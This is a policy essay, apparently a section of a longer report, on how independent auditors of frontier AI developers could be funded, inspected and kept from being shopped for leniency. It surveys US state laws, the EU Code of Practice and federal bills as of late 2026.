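Insurance works poorly when victims can't successfully sue developers for the harm they cause, because developers then have little to insure against. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) object that a draft recommended insurance to California's policymakers without mentioning that it depends on liability.

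The worst risks are also too large for an insurer to cover in full. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a model causes $100 billion of harm, and the insurer's policy pays at most $1 billion. An audit that halved that chance would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $5 million to the insurer, so the insurer would buy far too little auditing. A government could cover losses above the insurer's limit and charge developers for it, but it would have to estimate the risk itself.

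Insurers may not want to insure AI either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents because insurers lack data on the frequency and size of losses. It also recommends that governments license IVOs. Insurance might therefore change who hires the auditor without removing the need for one.

Developers could still shop among insurers. If ten insurers honestly estimated the same risk, the cheapest quote would usually come from one that had underestimated it. Shopping for an insurer is less harmful than shopping for an auditor, since the insurer would pay for its mistake, up to the policy limit.

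### Pooled funding and an inspector of auditors

Another way to break the financial tie is for developers to pay into a common fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI, which it estimates at about $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the auditors and pay them. Auditors would also have to move to another company after a set period, so that they didn't come to depend on one client.

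According to Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding. A pool prevents a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with more money, but it gives the people who run the fund a lot of power. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund and provide the first capital. If the Forum's developers also influenced appointments to the fund's board, they could collectively choose lenient auditors, even though no single company could.

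Rotation also loses expertise, because an embedded assessor may need months to learn how a developer's monitoring works, and a newcomer would have to start again. The fund could reduce this loss by replacing half of the team at a time.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The US Congress created the board in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need the government's final approval. They also recommend standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

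There is some evidence that such inspections help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing auditors in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls and to warn that a client might go out of business. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

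An inspector can also be compromised. Former PCAOB employees helped the accounting firm KPMG learn which of its audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Inspectors of AI auditors would need to keep secret which audits they plan to inspect, in a field where many people know each other and change jobs often.

If two auditors disagreed, an inspector could also compare their evidence and order a third audit. It would need access to the developer as well as to the auditors' files, because the evidence needed to resolve the disagreement might be in records that neither auditor saw.

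### The law at the end of 2026

The laws and bills differ in who picks the auditor, but none of them contains a voting rule for conflicting verdicts.

| Law, code or bill | Who picks the auditor | Who writes the pass criterion | If auditors differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, in its own safety framework | One audit a year satisfies the duty |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The client; the state designates or registers auditors | State law or a safety standard | Still open |
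| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Mostly the developer, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny | The AI Office decides what to make of the reports |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, among licensed IVOs | Congress, with details from regulators and the IVO | An official can order another assessment |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Nobody; the National Security Agency reviews the model | Federal agencies | There is only one reviewer |

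Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors will check whether developers follow their own stated protocols (Akerman), so a developer with weak protocols could pass easily.

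*Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), from the technology trade association NetChoice, objects that companies could face penalties of up to $3 million even though there are no recognised standards or certified auditors for this work. The objection is reasonable for tests of catastrophic risk, but an auditor doesn't need a settled science of AI safety to check whether a company ran a test it had promised to run.

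California Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It sets standards for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. An analysis for the State Assembly, written before the final amendments, defines an IVO as an auditor that a state agency has designated for its expertise. It covers audits that test either compliance with state law or performance against an "advanced safety standard".

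Customers can use a register to see who is qualified, but a developer can still choose the most lenient auditor on it. Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the most powerful developers should have to admit embedded assessors, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. The second question matters more for agreement between auditors, because a definition could cover what evidence an auditor needs and how to handle conflicting verdicts.

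Connecticut is testing a voluntary version. The state can approve up to five IVOs, and a certificate from one would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If certificates from all approved IVOs have the same legal value, the pilot uses the "one pass is enough" rule, which is the most vulnerable to shopping.

*European Union.* The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it commit to outside evaluation of models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be acceptable, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Each signatory picks its evaluators and defines and justifies the levels of risk it will accept. The AI Office receives both the developer's report on the model and the evaluators' findings. If these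 conflict, the Office can investigate, and the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the American proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July. Any developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess whether their precautions are adequate.

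The bill gives IVOs a common pass criterion. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the expected benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and large each is. Fathom praises the bill for holding developers and auditors to this one public standard. But two auditors with the same evidence could easily disagree about whether a developer meets it, because they may weigh benefits and risks differently. Each IVO also proposes its own tests and metrics when it applies for a licence, so their measurements may also differ.

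An IVO would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad report, although it could redact the public version. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would judge whether it is adequate. The bill fines developers for breaches such as refusing access or misrepresenting their response, but apparently not for an unfavourable assessment alone. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

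The bill's rules on licences resemble Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentive. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Losing the licence would be an IVO's main legal risk, because the bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. An IVO could protect itself by reporting every weakness it could think of, which would make serious warnings harder to notice. But the developer picks and pays the IVO, so an IVO that reported too many might lose its client. It's unclear which pressure would be stronger.

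An official at the Commerce Department could order another assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This resembles back-checking in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require a random sample or provide a rule for cases where the second assessment contradicts the first. Regulators could fill both gaps by having an IVO that the government chooses repeat a random sample of assessments, and by sending conflicting verdicts to a third IVO. They could also decide in advance whether the developer may keep using the model until the conflict is resolved.

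OpenAI backs the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Fathom reports that in an earlier blueprint, OpenAI wanted developers to choose their own auditors and the government to have only an advisory role. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, and supported safeguards against auditor shopping.

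Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. Gottheimer argues that private auditors lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

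A government reviewer stops developers from shopping for a lenient auditor and can act on its own verdict. But no second auditor would contradict it if it made a mistake, and the review covers only cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats. The bill also permits release if the government misses its deadline, so an overworked NSA would pass models by default.

Both federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and Crowell & Moring expects them to press for laws on frontier AI safety, with some Republican support (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). President Trump could veto such bills, and in September he chose a voluntary accord that lets each company hire its own auditor. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues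 (2026) write that the states may move faster than Congress. If they do, a developer might face different pass criteria in different states, and could pass in one and fail in another on the same evidence.
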